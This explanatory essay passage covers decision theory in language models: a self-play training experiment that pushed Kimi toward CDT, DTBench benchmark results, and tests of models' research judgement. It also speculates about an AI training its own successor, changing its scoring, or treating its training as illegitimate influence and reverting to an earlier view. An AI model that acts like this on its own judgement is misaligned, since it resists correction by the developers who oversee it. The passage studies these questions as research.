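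The experimenters sampled 16 answers to each prompt and scored each one by what it would earn on average against the other 15. They then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Suppose that 12 of the 16 cooperate:

- **Each cooperator** faces 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, and scores (11 − 4) ÷ 15, or about 0.47.
- **Each defector** faces 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, and scores (12 × 2) ÷ 15 = 1.6.

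The group's average is 0.75, so the training makes defection more likely. This happens whenever a group contains both kinds of answer. The training therefore pushes the model towards always defecting, which earns it 0, although always cooperating would have earned it 1.

The effect extended beyond the games. The trained model was 3.4 times as likely as before training to name CDT when asked in the abstract which decision theory is correct. Of its answers to 130 questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way.

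One commenter thought that an algorithm that lowers a model's average score must be badly broken. Another replied that the theory predicts the lower score, because standard reinforcement learning improves a policy while treating its opponents as fixed. The trained model would outscore the original against any fixed opponent. A CDT agent also treats its opponent as fixed when it compares the payoffs of cooperating and defecting.

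The experimenters chose a simple setting where the effect would be easy to observe, and they think it very unlikely that companies train models on games that directly mirror this one. Different scoring could reverse the effect. If a developer gave each copy the pair's combined score, mutual cooperation would earn 2 and a mixed pair would earn 1, so training would favour cooperation. Another training method makes small random changes to a network's weights and keeps the versions that score well. A slightly more cooperative version would then play against an equally cooperative copy, and might score well enough to be kept.

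The person or program that gives the scores matters too. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer, and found that their choices depend on both their own decision theory and the overseer's. Suppose the overseer scores a choice in Newcomb's problem before anyone opens the opaque box. An overseer who follows EDT would score one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, so even an agent that follows CDT would one-box, because its choice causes the score. If the overseer looked in the box first and scored the agent by its actual winnings, the agent's own theory would determine its choice.

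Companies have a commercial reason to make copies of their models work well together. In the discussion of the Kimi experiment, someone argued that this would lead them only to Son-of-CDT. A company's training run shapes every copy of its model, so even a company that reasons causally will want the copies to cooperate with one another. But it gains nothing from training them to cooperate with distant civilisations.

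The reply was that training doesn't select for Son-of-CDT so precisely. Rewarding cooperation strengthens whatever reasons for cooperating a model already has, and the model has learned most of those from people who defend EDT, FDT or updateless theories. The model might then apply those reasons to distant civilisations as well. But it could also learn to base its choices on what its developer would want it to do, and so adopt the developer's boundary.

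### What current models know and prefer

The 130 attitude questions come from DTBench, a collection that also includes 407 "capability" questions with correct answers. Oesterheld wrote most of them, and Emery Cooper independently checked them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes a DTBench question about whether a woman who is about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should buy and wear a sleep mask. If she follows EDT, she should, because with the mask on she would take one box, and the predictor would foresee this and supply the million.

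*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the capability questions right. Random guessing would get 40% right, according to the research group Epoch AI. A model like this can work out what each theory recommends in most of the cases researchers have thought of, so if it fails to correct its decision theory, it won't be because it doesn't know the alternatives.

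Models' stated preferences have moved away from CDT. When the Kimi experimenters asked which theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. The benchmark's developers found that models that do better on the capability questions also give EDT's answer to more of the attitude questions, with a correlation of about 0.8 across all models. A model's general ability still predicted its preference after the developers allowed for how well it understood a particular scenario, which suggests that the correlation is not only due to better models being better at working out what EDT recommends.

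Nobody knows what causes the trend. If reinforcement learning favours CDT, the trend should run the other way. One of the benchmark's developers takes it as a sign that companies are not yet doing much of the relevant multi-agent training. Others suspect that models pick up the view from online writing by FDT's supporters, in which case the preference might not last if companies start training models heavily against copies of themselves.

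The attitude scores also give only limited information about which theory a model prefers. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that an answer can agree with both theories or with neither, so a low CDT score doesn't imply a high EDT score. EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of the questions, so a high EDT score could reflect a preference for either.

Cooper reviewed the questions on which another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, did not fully agree with EDT, and found 16 that partly measure something other than agreement with EDT. In one, a programmer's AI assistant notices that her new program will learn to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT recommends. Opus 4.7 was asked four times whether the assistant must warn her, and said no each time. That counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT might also think a warning unnecessary.

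Small changes of wording can affect a model's answers more than the decision theory at issue does. Before its training, Kimi never said that cooperating with one's twin is irrational, and afterwards it said so 18 times out of 20. Yet when the experimenters asked the trained model whether LessWrong, a forum where one-boxing is popular, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it answered no all 20 times. In a separate test, Claude Fable 5 two-boxed under the default wording and one-boxed when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

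### Whether models can judge a disputed question

An AI that corrected its decision theory through philosophy, as Wei Dai hopes, would have to judge arguments without an answer key. Models are worse at this than at working out what a theory implies. Cooper and colleagues also asked models to rate 1,461 arguments on subjects including decision theory, and compared the ratings with those of experts. Even the best models matched the experts' ratings much less closely than the disagreements among experts would allow.

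A test of research judgement gave a similar result. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety experiments. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the proposal the researchers preferred in 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so in 77%.

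Guessing would give 50%, and each model's margin of error is about 10 points either way, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from chance. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

These proposals were for experiments, and a model could be poor at choosing experiments but good at philosophy. The researchers' labels are also open to question. A commenter on *TASTE* thought that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion. Still, we have little reason to trust an AI's choice between decision theories if it can't reliably tell a strong proposal from a weak one.

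### Commitments and successors

An AI with poor judgement could do lasting damage if it made binding commitments. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to look for cases where current models endorse commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, or fail to consider such improvements when they are relevant. It would share the results with safety teams at AI companies. The center's agenda gives no test results, but its researchers say that current models have mostly reasoned poorly about these improvements, even when given a lot of background material.

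The center expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes negotiations, and is unsure how much it can learn about later models from today's. It also worries that a model trained to be wary of commitments in general might delay one that would have prevented a conflict. The center therefore plans to focus on clear mistakes in reasoning rather than on how models bargain overall.

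A model's answers to these questions are weak evidence of how it would rewrite itself. DTBench asks what someone should do in a described situation, and the Kimi experiment trained a model to make moves in a game. Neither gives a model control over its successor. A more direct test would let a model design the program that will face the 6am and 8am predictors, with something the model cares about at stake, and check whether its design treats the two predictors differently.

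Even a model that sincerely preferred FDT might not produce an FDT successor. The argument that an AI would correct itself assumes that it can rewrite its decision theory like any other part of its code. In a trained network, the disposition to one-box or two-box is spread across many weights, and nobody knows how to find and replace it. The model would probably have to train its successor, as its own developers trained it. If it used standard reinforcement learning and scored each copy separately, the training could turn a cooperative model into one that defects, as the Kimi experimenters did deliberately.

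A model that noticed this could change the scoring. One commenter wondered whether the trained Kimi, if told how it came to favour CDT, would regard the training as an illegitimate influence and return to its earlier view. To correct itself by argument in this way, the model would have to give its reasons more weight than its trained habits.
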